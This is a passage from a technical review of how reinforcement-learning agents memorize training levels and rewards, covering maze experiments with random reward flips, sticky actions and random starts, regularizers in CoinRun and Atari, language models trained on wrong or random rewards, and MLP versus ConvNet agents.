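Two months after the maze study, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau published a similar test on control tasks, with a result that at first looks different. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Thrower, a simulated arm throws a ball into a box. The experimenters divided the range of possible states into three regions. For each training seed and region, they multiplied the reward, with a certain probability, by a random number between −1 and 1 that stayed the same for that seed.

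With one training seed, the agents learned the altered rewards, but with 100 seeds they mostly learned the original task. When the experimenters altered the rewards in every region, the 100-seed agents' performance in Cartpole collapsed. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau concluded that the network lacked the capacity to memorize the random rewards of 100 seeds.

Capacity alone seems an unlikely reason. A hundred seeds with three regions each have only 300 multipliers, whereas the maze agents stored the signs of up to 5,000 objects. More plausibly, the Cartpole agent cannot tell which seed it is on. Its input is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotational speed. The seed sets where the episode starts, but episodes from different seeds soon pass through similar states, which can have opposite rewards. The agent can then do little better than learn the average. In the maze, the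 layout identifies the level at every step.

In their test, the average reward also remains useful when more of the rewards are altered. Their random multiplier averages zero, so if they alter half of the regions, the average reward is half the original and keeps its sign everywhere. An agent that ignores the alterations can still learn the true task from it. In the maze, flipping signs with probability p multiplies the average reward by 1 − 2p, which is zero at p = 0.5. The fair comparison for p = 0.5 is therefore their most extreme setting, in which they altered every region and the average reward is also zero.

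The two studies also measured success differently. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau scored the agents on the original reward, so their curves are only indirect evidence of memorization. As they point out, this makes Cartpole a weak test. An agent trained on any altered reward that favors keeping the episode going will also learn to balance the pole, and so will score well on the original task.

Thrower is harder to explain in this way, because the position of the box varies with the seed and could help the agent recognize the seed. The difference there may come from the network, the amount of training or the task itself. Another of their experiments agrees better with the maze study. An agent moved over an image of a handwritten digit, uncovering parts of it, and had to name the digit. Some or all of the images had random labels. Once it had a larger network, the agent memorized a training set of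 10,000 images perfectly.

### Finding a reward before memorizing it

Random rewards are only partly comparable to random labels. An image classifier receives the label of every training image on every pass, whatever it predicted, but an agent learns an object's reward only by taking the object. The agent therefore cannot memorize the reward of an object it never takes.

Exploration is a minor obstacle in BASIC mazes because the room is small, and an untrained agent that wanders for 200 steps will come across many of the objects. In a TUNNEL maze, the agent may go many episodes without finding an object at the end of a long corridor. Poor exploration could therefore explain part of the lower training reward in TUNNEL, along with limited capacity and harder navigation.

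An agent's earlier learning can also keep it from discovering exceptions. At p = 0.2, four bombs in five are harmful, and an agent that has learned to avoid bombs will rarely find out that the bomb in a particular level is valuable. The entropy bonus makes such discoveries more likely. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because it receives the correct label for each exception regardless of what it predicts.

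### Language models trained on wrong answers

Language models show the same dependence on discovery. Developers often train them by reinforcement on questions with known answers. The model writes several solutions to a question, and a program rewards those whose final answer matches the reference. A common method, GRPO, calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

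Suppose the reference answer is wrong. If one of eight solutions matches it, that solution receives an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4, so training makes the wrong answer more probable. If none matches, all eight have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the wrong answer active in the first case and inactive in the second.

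Inactive wrong answers still do damage because they waste training. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with such answers for 10% of its questions, it then averaged 44.5% on six mathematics tests. With 50%, it averaged 36.1%. In their other runs, the model at first improved at a similar rate on questions with right and wrong reference answers, and only later fell behind on those with wrong ones. Arpit and colleagues found a similar order in image classifiers, which learned common patterns first and exceptions later.

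Models differ in how readily they fit wrong answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some reference answers with the model's own most frequent mistake, so that the model could easily find the wrong answers. When a Llama model was trained on mathematics, its training reward rose almost equally fast whether none or 90% of the answers were wrong, but its test results got worse once half were wrong. Qwen models, which had seen much more mathematics beforehand, kept improving on the tests when up to 70% of the training answers were wrong. As in the mazes, the training reward alone was not enough to tell whether the Llama model was learning mathematics or memorizing answers.

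Such experiments require answers that are actually wrong. Earlier studies had reported that models learned nearly as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, but Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one of the datasets were correct. After they removed these, training on the rest gave 8 to 10% lower accuracy than training on correct answers. When they used random whole numbers as reference answers, the model performed worse than before training. A model will seldom guess such a number, so a fixed answer can be almost impossible to find even if the model could in principle memorize it.

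### Rewards drawn afresh each time

The maze test and the experiments with wrong answers both depend on keeping the false information fixed. If the game instead drew new reward signs at p = 0.5 in every episode, a diamond that earned the agent a point in one episode might lose it a point in the next. Remembering the earlier reward would not help, and the agent's average reward could not rise much above zero, no matter how large its network was or how long it trained.

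Some studies of language models use this second kind of randomness. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defines a random reward as a coin toss independent of the question and the answer. The same answer to the same question can earn 1 one time and 0 the next, so there is nothing to memorize.

Some models improve even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2 on the same solutions with the same coin-toss rewards, which carried no information about which answers were correct. The earlier version started at 2.5% on arithmetic problems and never finished above 9.5% in 16 runs. The later version started at 13.5% and reached 80% in its best run, although its average gain was only 4.5 percentage points.

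Mao and colleagues suggest that random updates sometimes strengthen abilities that a model already has. To test this, they replaced the questions with random text, leaving no problem to solve. A still later version of OLMo-2 started at 20.5% accuracy and reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem. When the whole prompt was random text, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

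## Adding randomness during training: what it improved and what it left

Researchers had added randomness to Atari games to defeat methods whose memory is much cruder than a neural network's.

### Brute and the deterministic Atari games

Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm called Brute that exploits the lack of randomness in Atari games. It keeps a tree of the move sequences it has tried and the rewards they earned, which it can measure in a single try. Brute works back from the ends of the branches to find the best continuation from each point, then replays the best sequence so far, with an occasional random move to search for a better one. The tree also stores the screen images, but Brute doesn't need to interpret them because the same moves always produce the same images.

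In an early evaluation, Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Machado and colleagues later ran it on five games alongside DQN, the deep Q-learning agent that first reached human-level scores on many Atari games. They tested both with and without sticky actions, which make the game sometimes repeat the player's previous choice of action. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training:

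| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, Brute lost more than 60% of its score in every game, because after a single unexpected repeat the rest of a recorded action sequence may no longer fit the state of the game. DQN lost at most 11%, and in two games it scored slightly higher.

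Machado and colleagues also reproduce an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, who trained one kind of Atari agent with and without random disturbances. The agents trained with disturbances scored lower in undisturbed games but held up better in disturbed ones. Randomness during training can therefore discourage an agent from relying on a fixed sequence of moves. But these tests all used games the agents had practised. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether randomness would also work as a regularizer in the mazes, improving agents' performance on levels they had never seen.

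### How the randomness works

A3C already has one source of randomness, a stochastic policy (one that samples its actions) with an entropy bonus. If π(a) is the probability of action a, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

With five actions, the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61, when all are equally likely. It is 0.22 when one action has a probability of 0.96 and the others 0.01 each, and 0 when the agent is certain to take one action. Even with the largest weight Zhang and colleagues used, 0.05, the entropy bonus was at most 0.08 per step.

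A policy can have high entropy without varied behaviour, because some actions have the same effect. Agents in the Procgen games choose among 15 actions, but only 4 to 11 of these have distinct effects, depending on the game. Keshari found that 32 to 66% of the entropy of trained policies came from actions with identical effects. Maze agents have less room for such redundancy, although staying still and pushing against a wall both leave the agent where it is.

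Random starts are a second source of randomness. Atari researchers vary the start by making the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, or by letting it take over partway through a human player's game. Machado and colleagues point out that methods like Brute still do well under both schemes, since the game is deterministic after the start. The maze game varies the start more directly, by putting the agent in a random position each time it plays a level and leaving the walls, objects and rewards unchanged. A BASIC maze with 49 free cells, five of which hold objects, has 44 possible starting positions.

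Sticky actions interfere throughout the episode. If aₜ is the action that the agent chooses at step t, the environment carries out

- aₜ with probability 1 − ζ
- aₜ₋₁ with probability ζ

Zhang and colleagues set the stickiness, ζ, to 0.25, following Machado and colleagues. Stickiness doesn't affect an agent walking in a straight line, because its previous and current choices are the same. When the agent tries to turn, it has a one in four chance of going a step too far or bumping into a wall, which carries a penalty of 0.01. If it chooses the turn again at the next step, the turn succeeds. In an alternative version, the environment repeats the action it last carried out instead of the one the agent last chose, so an old action can persist for several steps.

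### Results in the mazes

All the agents in the original experiments had stochastic policies and an entropy bonus, including those that earned 2.1 on ten training mazes and −0.1 on new ones. That much randomness does not prevent overfitting. We can't tell whether it reduced overfitting, because the study had no runs without the bonus and did not compare small and large weights on it.

Zhang and colleagues trained agents with random starts, with sticky actions and with both, varying the number of training levels and using flip probabilities from 0 to 0.5. On BASIC mazes, random starts improved the test rewards "a bit", but the agents still fitted even random-reward levels almost perfectly. The near-perfect fit presumably applies to training sets of up to 1,000 levels, since agents trained without added noise had earned only 1.2 on 10,000 random-reward levels. Sticky actions gave very similar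 results, with or without random starts.

On BLOCKS mazes, the combination made it harder for agents to fit many random-reward levels. The noise may have interfered with learning the reward signs. It may also have lowered the agents' reward after they had learned the signs, since a sticky action can push an agent onto a harmful object it would otherwise have avoided. Measuring the same agents' reward on the training levels with the noise switched off would distinguish between these explanations.

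On TUNNEL mazes, the agents earned about as much reward in training with noise as without it. Their test rewards improved, but Zhang and colleagues still observed serious overfitting. It is unclear why noise hindered memorization in BLOCKS but not in TUNNEL. Perhaps an agent that overshoots a turn in a corridor often hits a wall, while in an open room it may land on an object.

### Why the agent can still recognize its levels

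Random starts and sticky actions move the agent around within a level, but they don't change the map it sees. At every step, the agent can still identify the level from the walls and remaining objects. Each object's reward is also the same wherever the agent starts, so if the bomb is valuable in a random-reward level, it is valuable from all 44 starting positions. The agent still has to memorize only about 4 bits per level.

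Weltevrede and colleagues describe this limit in terms of reachability. A state is reachable if some policy could encounter it during training, and a level (which they call a context) is reachable if its starting state is. Moving the agent to another cell of a training maze produces a reachable level, because the agent could have walked there, but the test mazes are unreachable.

An agent that has learned the best action in every reachable state will play every reachable level perfectly, even if it has only stored those actions in a huge table. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore question whether success on reachable levels should count as generalization. A BASIC maze has at most 784 states, and noise changes how often the agent visits each state but adds almost no new ones.

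Noise can still help on unreachable levels by making some kinds of memorization fail in training. In the earlier example of five-by-five rooms, room 1 has a block in the top left corner and a diamond beside the left wall, two cells from the middle. An agent that always starts in the middle can learn to go left whenever it sees a block in that corner. With random starts, it may begin in the bottom left corner and have to go up to reach the diamond. The block no longer predicts the right move, so the agent gains more from using the diamond's position.

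But the agent could instead memorize where the diamond is in each room. For example, when it sees a block in the top left corner, it would walk to the middle of the left wall from wherever it is. This would earn the full reward in training from any starting position but fail in a new room with the diamond elsewhere. Random starts therefore rule out memorized routes but not memorized locations. This may be why test rewards in the mazes rose only slightly, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

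### Random actions in CoinRun

Noise worked much better in the platform game CoinRun, where Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels. Without extra regularizers, the agents completed 99.16% of the training levels and 80.25% of new ones. The experimenters then tried to narrow this gap with several methods from supervised learning:

- L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights
- dropout
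- data augmentation, which covers random rectangles of the image with random colours
- batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network

All four methods from supervised learning improved generalization, though dropout helped less than L2 regularization. The experimenters also tried two ways of adding randomness. In one set of runs, a random action replaced the agent's choice with probability ε at each step. In the other, they increased the entropy bonus above its usual weight of 0.01. The two gave similar improvements, and each helped more than any of the supervised learning methods.

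The comparison is somewhat uneven. The agents with added randomness learned more slowly, so Cobbe and colleagues trained them for 512 million steps. The agents with dropout also got 512 million, but those with L2 regularization got 256 million. The researchers expected the benefit of added randomness to vary widely between games and to be smaller in games that already involve a lot of chance.

CoinRun levels differ in layout, so the test levels are unreachable in Weltevrede and colleagues' sense, as in the mazes. The agent's view of the game may explain part of the difference. A CoinRun agent receives an image centred on its character, and a gap or a monster can look much the same in many levels. A random action may put the agent slightly too close to a gap, and learning to recover from there is useful at similar gaps elsewhere. The maze agent always sees the entire map, so it has enough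 information to identify the level even from an unusual position.

The strength of the noise also matters. Cobbe and colleagues compared test scores across several values of ε and several entropy bonuses, but the maze study reports training with only one level of stickiness. Random actions and sticky actions are also not interchangeable, because only random actions can interrupt a straight run.

*An Empirical Study on Hyperparameters and their Interdependence for RL Generalization* (Song, Du and Jackson, 2019) compared the weight change that would most increase reward on the training levels with the one that would most increase it on the test levels. In an artificial environment, both random and sticky actions made the two changes more alike and improved test performance. All the levels in that environment follow the same rules and differ only in their starting state, so noise might carry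 an agent from a training level into states that resemble those of a test level, which no amount of stickiness can do in a maze.

Song and colleagues also found better test performance in CoinRun when agents took random actions with a probability of 0.1 during training. But the benefit depended on other settings, especially the batch size, which is the amount of experience used for each update. A narrower range of batch sizes worked well with added noise, so an experimenter who adds noise without adjusting the other settings could underestimate how much it can help.

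Noise also combines poorly with other regularizers. Cobbe and colleagues had little success when they combined random actions or high entropy bonuses with the methods from supervised learning. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019), the CoinRun baseline already used data augmentation and weight decay, which is closely related to the L2 penalty. Adding almost any other previously proposed regularizer made the agents perform worse. The paper suggests that random regularizers can make training unstable, and that this instability may outweigh their benefits if the agent is already protected against overfitting in other ways.

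### Exploring before each attempt

Explore-Go, a method from Weltevrede and colleagues, is similar to random starts. During training, the agent explores freely for a random number of steps, then pursues the goal as normal from wherever it has ended up. The main agent learns only from the second part, and in test episodes it skips the exploration.

An illustrative experiment on Explore-Go uses a small cross-shaped grid in which the agent starts at the end of an arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own starting arm and background colour, so the colour perfectly predicts the correct move. Agents trained with PPO solved all four levels but often failed when the background was white. Explore-Go agents could wander from one arm to another before each attempt, so they encountered every arm in every colour. The colour then no longer predicted the move, and they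 did significantly better on white backgrounds.

In Four Rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, with doorways in new positions. Explore-Go helped both PPO and DQN agents, over 20 runs each. The researchers counted the exploratory steps toward the training budget, so the Explore-Go agents improved despite learning from less data. Most of the study's tasks require the agent to reach a particular place or position. In two robot-control tasks where the agents received measurements instead of images, the advantage was slight and may have been due to chance.

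More exploration does not always lead to better generalization. Weltevrede and colleagues also trained DQN agents that kept exploring throughout each episode. These agents tried a larger share of the possible actions than the Explore-Go agents, but they did worse on new levels and their value estimates were less accurate. DQN estimates the value of an action partly from the estimated value of the next state, and an agent that keeps exploring rarely sees the results of playing well from that state. It may then learn from wrong values, which can create new misleading patterns.

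Random starts in the mazes should largely avoid this problem, because the agent plays normally from its new position and A3C learns from what follows. Inaccurate values therefore probably don't explain the small improvement there. Zhang and colleagues found a benefit, as did Weltevrede and colleagues, but the two studies' games, algorithms and numbers of levels differ too much to compare the sizes of the benefits.

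### Where training without noise did better

Noise also makes a task harder to learn, and sometimes this outweighs its benefits. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of agents on small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. One group trained and was tested in a noisy game, while the other trained in the normal game and faced the noise only in the test. In several of the 60 game variants, the second group did better, even though the first had practised under the test conditions.

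Bono and colleagues added noise to the rules of the game. They calculated the probability of every possible change from one state to another, then added random amounts to those probabilities, so a ghost in Pac-Man could occasionally make a move that the normal rules do not allow. In other variants, they changed how the ghosts or the opponent's paddle behaved, and again found cases where agents did better when the training conditions differed from the test conditions.

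Bono and colleagues traced the results partly to exploration. When agents trained in the normal and noisy games had tried largely the same actions in the same states, those from the normal game tended to do as well or better. When the two groups had explored different parts of the game, the agents from the noisy game usually did better. Training without noise may therefore work well if the agent still sees the situations that matter.

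Bono and colleagues ran their main experiments with methods that store a separate value for each action in each state, without a neural network, and they leave open how far their conclusions apply to deep reinforcement learning. In the noise experiments, both groups were tested on the same grid they trained on, so the results concern how best to prepare an agent for noise and do not measure whether noise prevents it from memorizing a layout.

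### Regularizers that the maze study did not test

Adding noise raised test rewards on the BASIC and TUNNEL mazes, so it reduced overfitting there. It did not make up for a lack of training levels, and agents could still memorize random rewards. These findings apply to A3C agents that see the whole maze, with random starts and a stickiness of 0.25. Other kinds or amounts of noise might help more, and the CoinRun results give some reason to expect this.

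Zhang and colleagues did not test L2 regularization, dropout or data augmentation, so their study cannot show that regularizers in general fail in mazes. Data augmentation would be especially interesting to test because it changes what the agent sees. For example, randomly covering parts of the map would make it harder to recognize a level from a few details. It could also hide a diamond or wall the agent needs to see, so the experimenter would have to choose the changes carefully.

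The random-reward levels would be a good way to compare these methods. A regularizer that mainly hinders memorization, as dropout did in image classifiers, should lower the training reward at p = 0.5 but leave it close to 2.1 at p = 0.

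## Noise at test time, and what the agents had learned

Researchers have also used randomness to test trained agents. They train an agent without noise, then score it on the same levels with noise added. An agent that relies on memorization should do badly when something unexpected happens, while one with a general skill should recover. The method suits Atari games because it needs no new levels.

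The best-known evidence that noise exposes memorization comes from Machado and colleagues, who found that sticky actions sharply lowered the scores of Brute, which replays recorded moves, but hardly affected DQN. Both methods had learned in the same noisy games they were scored in, so the result doesn't show how a neural network trained without noise performs when noise is added at test time. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their mazes, where they could compare the outcome with the agents' reward on new levels.

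### High scores despite the noise

Agents trained without random starts or sticky actions were scored on their training levels with sticky actions, with random starts, and with both. On BASIC mazes, overfitted agents kept high scores in all three conditions, including agents trained on random rewards and agents trained on ten levels, which averaged −0.1 on new mazes.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the stickiness, ζ, from 0 to almost 1 for agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 BASIC levels. The curves of reward against stickiness looked almost the same for all four groups, so no one could tell from the curves alone which agents fail in new mazes.

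According to the paper's appendix, 100 training levels are enough on BASIC. This claim conflicts with the test reward of 1.2 and does not fit these curves either. If all the ways of testing gave similar scores there, the noisy scores would also be about 1.2 and would expose the overfitting. But the stickiness curves for 100 levels look like those for 10,000. Perhaps the graphs and the table come from different runs, or the authors used "similar" loosely.

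### Two definitions of sticky actions

The stickiness curves cover both the default version of sticky actions, which repeats the agent's previous choice, and the alternative, which repeats the game's previous move.

In the default version, a new choice takes effect at most one step late if the agent repeats it. Even ζ = 0.99 is therefore little more than a constant one-step delay. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents tolerate this because successive situations are usually so similar that an action chosen for one also helps in the next.

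In the alternative version, a new choice is delayed by ζ/(1 − ζ) steps on average, which is a third of a step at ζ = 0.25, 9 steps at 0.9 and 99 steps at 0.99. The episode also begins with "stay" as the previous move. At ζ = 0.99, only about two of the agent's choices take effect in 200 steps, and in 13% of episodes none do. No player could solve a maze under these conditions. Scores turn negative at high stickiness for every group of agents, so this version of the test cannot separate the groups either.

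Zhang and colleagues credit the default version to Machado and colleagues, whose formula matches it. However, the text of Machado and colleagues' paper describes repeating the action that the game last executed, and Atari software works this way. According to Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the documentation of the standard Atari toolkit, the game repeats "the previously executed action" with a default probability of 0.25. The developers chose the highest value at which human testers noticed no lag. The code in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* and in Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* also repeats the executed action. At ζ = 0.25 the difference is small, since in the alternative version a new choice has only a 6% chance of being delayed by two steps or more.

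### Three agents in their mazes

To find out why noise had so little effect, Zhang and colleagues drew the paths of three agents step by step. They chose mazes they considered representative, but they warn that a single play can go well or badly by chance, so the drawings illustrate the averages and are not independent evidence for them.

Agent-1 trained on ten TUNNEL levels. In one of its training mazes, it collects both diamonds and heads for the key in about 30 steps, earning the maximum reward of 2.1. With sticky actions it takes longer but still earns nearly the maximum, even at ζ = 0.99 in the default version.

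Zhang and colleagues then started Agent-1 in the bottom right corner of the same maze. It stayed trapped there for all 200 steps and collected nothing. It lost 1.34 to wall penalties, which means it walked into walls 134 times. With the timeout penalty, its score was −2.34.

In a maze it had never seen, Agent-1 started in the top left corner and took a diamond within a few steps, but it never got out of that part of the maze. By the end it had lost 0.48 to walls, and the timeout cost it another 1:

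1 − 0.48 − 1 = −0.48

Agent-2 had trained on 10,000 levels. From the corner where Agent-1 got stuck, it reached a diamond and then the key in about ten steps. It skipped the other diamond, which was far away, although fetching it carried no penalty. From another corner it earned the full reward of 2.1.

Agent-3 had trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards. In the maze shown, the bomb and the thunderbolt were worth +1 each and the diamonds −1 each. Starting from a random position, Agent-3 collected the bomb and the thunderbolt, walked around both diamonds and finished at the key. It could find its way through the maze from an unfamiliar position and had learned which objects gave positive rewards in this layout.

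The drawings omit the last step of each play, so the scores below include the key's 0.1 or the timeout penalty from that step. Agent-1 and Agent-2 played the same training maze, and Agent-3 played a different one.

| Agent | Training maze, sticky actions | Training maze, random start | New maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | 2.07 (ζ = 0.25), 2.07 (ζ = 0.99) | −2.34 | −0.48 |
| Agent-2 | 1.09 (ζ = 0.25) | 1.1, 2.1 | not shown |
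| Agent-3 | 1.08 (ζ = 0.25) | 2.1 | not shown |

In these plays, the worst overfitter ranked first under sticky actions. A repeated move pushed Agent-2 onto the bomb, which lost it a point, and another pushed Agent-3 onto a diamond. Zhang and colleagues expect such accidents to happen to all agents about equally often, so their effect on the ranking should even out over many plays. But the accidents add noise to each score without measuring what the agent has learned.

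For agents like Agent-2 and Agent-3, the paper gives only average rewards in new mazes. On BASIC these were 2.1 and −0.1.

### A soft lookup table

Agent-1 and Agent-3 had memorized different things about their levels. Zhang and colleagues describe what Agent-1 had learned as a "soft" lookup table, which links situations in the training mazes to actions that worked there and tolerates small deviations. Sticky actions displace the agent by a cell or so. Because the agent samples its actions, it had probably strayed into most of the neighbouring cells during training and learned how to continue from them. It was less likely to have learned this for remote corners, which an agent seldom visits once it has settled on a route.

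This may also explain why random starts exposed Agent-1 in a TUNNEL maze but did not lower the scores of overfitted agents much on BASIC. In an empty room with 7 × 7 free cells, no two cells are more than 12 steps apart, and nothing blocks the way back to a familiar route. In a tunnel maze, a random start can put the agent at the end of a corridor it has hardly ever entered. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

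Robots provide a more explicit example of a soft lookup table. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to control a robot arm by imitating 30 human demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between the training positions, the network almost exactly reproduced one of the neighbouring movements instead of blending them. It even reproduced a demonstrated movement when they showed it pictures of a cat and a dog.

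He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. Their program compares the current camera images with those from the demonstrations and plays back the short sequence of movements stored with the closest match. On small datasets it performed as well as the original network and ran about 300 times faster. The robot looks again after each sequence, so it can correct an error by retrieving a different one. Such a table withstands disturbances as long as some stored situation is close enough to the current one. The program can also raise a warning when none is, which Agent-1 could not do.

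### A general skill with memorized rewards

Agent-3 had learned to navigate and had memorized only the rewards. It had to learn navigation because memorizing a separate route from every starting point in each of 1,000 mazes would take far more storage than one general method.

Random starts do not expose this kind of memorization, because an agent that can navigate will still recognize the maze and use its stored knowledge from any starting point. Similarly, if a delivery robot could drive well in any building but had memorized which doors were unlocked in its training buildings, starting it in a different corridor of one of those buildings would not reveal what it had memorized.

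Both kinds of memorization fail in a new maze, because Agent-1 has no stored routes for it and Agent-3 has no stored rewards. Agent-3's failure is partly built into the random-reward test. Testing an agent both in new mazes and from distant starts in its training mazes is more informative than either test alone. An agent that fails both tests has not learned to navigate reliably. An agent that fails only in new mazes may have a useful general skill and lack only knowledge that it could not have carried over from training.

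### When a small disturbance is enough

Noise can expose memorization if it disrupts what the agent has memorized. It disrupts Brute's recorded moves but doesn't change the layout of a maze.

A small gridworld experiment shows that a neural network can be as fragile as Brute in this respect. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) placed an agent in a maze with two possible goals at the far end. A green or purple signal at the start shows which goal is correct, and afterwards the agent sees only its own location. The agent can remember the signal, but once it always takes the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, it can work out where to go from its location alone.

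The experimenters then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal, although they could have taken the same paths in the original maze. They had coped with the ice early in training but lost this ability as they settled on fixed routes. DQN agents with a replay buffer of their last 100,000 steps were not affected, because the buffer still contained experience from before they had settled. DQN agents with a buffer of only 10,000 steps also got worse.

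The learning rule can also matter. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, used a corridor where the agent has to fetch a key at one end and open a door at the other. An agent that always starts near the key can come to treat being near the door as proof that it has the key. If it then starts near the door, it walks there without the key. Agents that learned from plain estimates of an action's value failed in this way, but those that learned from advantages did not. An advantage shrinks as an action becomes routine, so habits influence the weights less. Training batch size and advantage scaling also mattered. A3C uses advantages, yet Agent-1 still failed from a distant start, so advantages do not protect an agent in every task.

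Noise can also lower an agent's score for reasons largely unrelated to memorization. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained agents to play the Atari game Breakout without noise, using a network whose convolutional layers kept their random initial weights. With sticky actions at ζ = 0.25, three of these agents lost between 41% and 93% of their reward. Nearly the same neurons remained active, however, and Norton concludes that the agents had tuned their timing to a game without delays. A paddle that arrives a moment late in Breakout misses the ball, while a late turn in the mazes usually adds a step or two. The same amount of noise is therefore a much harder test in Breakout than in the mazes, whatever the agents have memorized.

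### Distant starts in other tasks

Tests from unfamiliar positions have also exposed weaknesses in larger tasks. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) let one agent control a simulated robot for a while and then handed control to another. They took the handover positions from successful runs, so a competent agent should have been able to continue. In Humanoid, whose two-legged robot is hard to balance, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of handovers from other PPO agents. Each agent had its own way of holding the body upright and often could not recover from another agent's posture. In Ant, whose robot has four legs, PPO agents failed in only about 4% of handovers.

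Lan and colleagues also tested agents trained to be robust to small errors in their observations. In Humanoid, these agents still failed in 63 to 77% of handovers, depending on the kind of agent previously in control. Coping with small disturbances and with distant starts are evidently separate abilities, as they were for Agent-1.

Researchers still use random starts as a test. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them in BabyAI, a gridworld where the agent follows written instructions, such as to pick up a key. The experimenters placed each agent at ten random positions in every room that an earlier version of the agent had been able to reach, to check whether it could solve the task from elsewhere in the same level. An agent like Agent-1 would fail this test, but one like Agent-3 could pass.

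### Changing the level itself

A stricter test changes something that the agent could not have changed by playing. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could edit its contents. The player in Amidar moves along a grid of lines, earns points for each line it completes and has to avoid five enemies. The researchers distinguish three levels of difficulty:

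- repetition: situations that the agent meets when it follows its own policy
- interpolation: situations that it could have reached by playing differently
- extrapolation: valid situations that no way of playing could have produced

Sticky actions and random starts in a training maze test interpolation. A new maze tests extrapolation, which concerns what Weltevrede and colleagues call unreachable states.

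Witty and colleagues tested interpolation by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions, or by letting it take over from a human or another agent. To test extrapolation, they edited the game before it began, for example by removing enemies or marking a few lines as already complete. In one example, a single completed line cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent closer to finishing the level. Agents did worst when the experimenters filled in lines or moved the player's starting position. The agents often stood still until an enemy caught them. Agents that had begun each training episode with 50 random actions got almost twice as much reward in the edited games.

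Atari's original software does not allow such edits, which is one reason researchers turned to sticky actions. But Zhang and colleagues recommend separate training and test levels even for games that already involve chance. If a test has to use the training levels, they prefer random starts to sticky actions in their own mazes.

Held-out tasks are informative only if they differ enough from the training tasks. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) compared language models trained by reinforcement learning on a set of training questions with models trained directly on the test questions. Both did almost equally well on the test. Models trained to imitate example answers showed the usual large gap between the two. The study argues that unseen questions alone may no longer be a sufficient test of generalization for language models trained by reinforcement learning.

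## How network architecture changes what is memorized

All the maze agents described so far used ConvNets. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) on the BASIC mazes to test whether the type of network affects how well an agent memorizes its training levels and plays new ones.

### Shared filters and separate weights

Their hypothesis concerns inductive bias, the kinds of solution a network favours before it sees any data. In an ordinary maze, an object is worth the same wherever it lies, which suits a ConvNet's shared filters. If training strengthens a filter that responds to a diamond just to the right of the agent, the filter also responds to that arrangement everywhere else in the maze.

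An MLP connects every input to every unit of the next layer, with separate weights for each cell. In a room of 7 × 7 free cells, a diamond can lie directly to the right of the agent in 42 places, and nothing in the MLP's structure makes it treat these cases alike.

With few training levels, some of an MLP's weights never change. The red diamond has one input per cell, which is 1 if the diamond is there and 0 otherwise. Training does not change the weights attached to an input that is always 0. If the generator places objects uniformly, ten levels leave about 40 of the 49 cells without a red diamond, and 100 levels leave about 6. When a new maze has a red diamond in one of those cells, the MLP processes that input with its initial random weights. With 1,000 levels, nearly every object has appeared in every cell, though not in every combination with the others.

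Random reward flips tie an object's value to the level instead, so at p = 0.5 the ConvNet's bias should bring no advantage.

### MLPs and ConvNets in the BASIC mazes

The MLPs had two or three hidden layers of 64 to 1,024 units. A third group of agents used larger ConvNets, the biggest with seven layers of 512 filters each. Each table cell gives the rewards of MLPs, standard ConvNets and larger ConvNets, in that order, again averaged over the three runs with the best training reward.

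| Training levels | p = 0, training | p = 0, test | p = 0.5, training | p = 0.5, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 / 2.1 / 2.1 | −0.6 / −0.1 / −0.3 | 2.1 / 2.1 / 2.1 | −0.4 / −0.6 / −0.9 |
| 100 | 2.1 / 2.1 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.2 / 1.4 | 2.0 / 2.1 / 2.1 | −0.4 / −0.6 / −0.4 |
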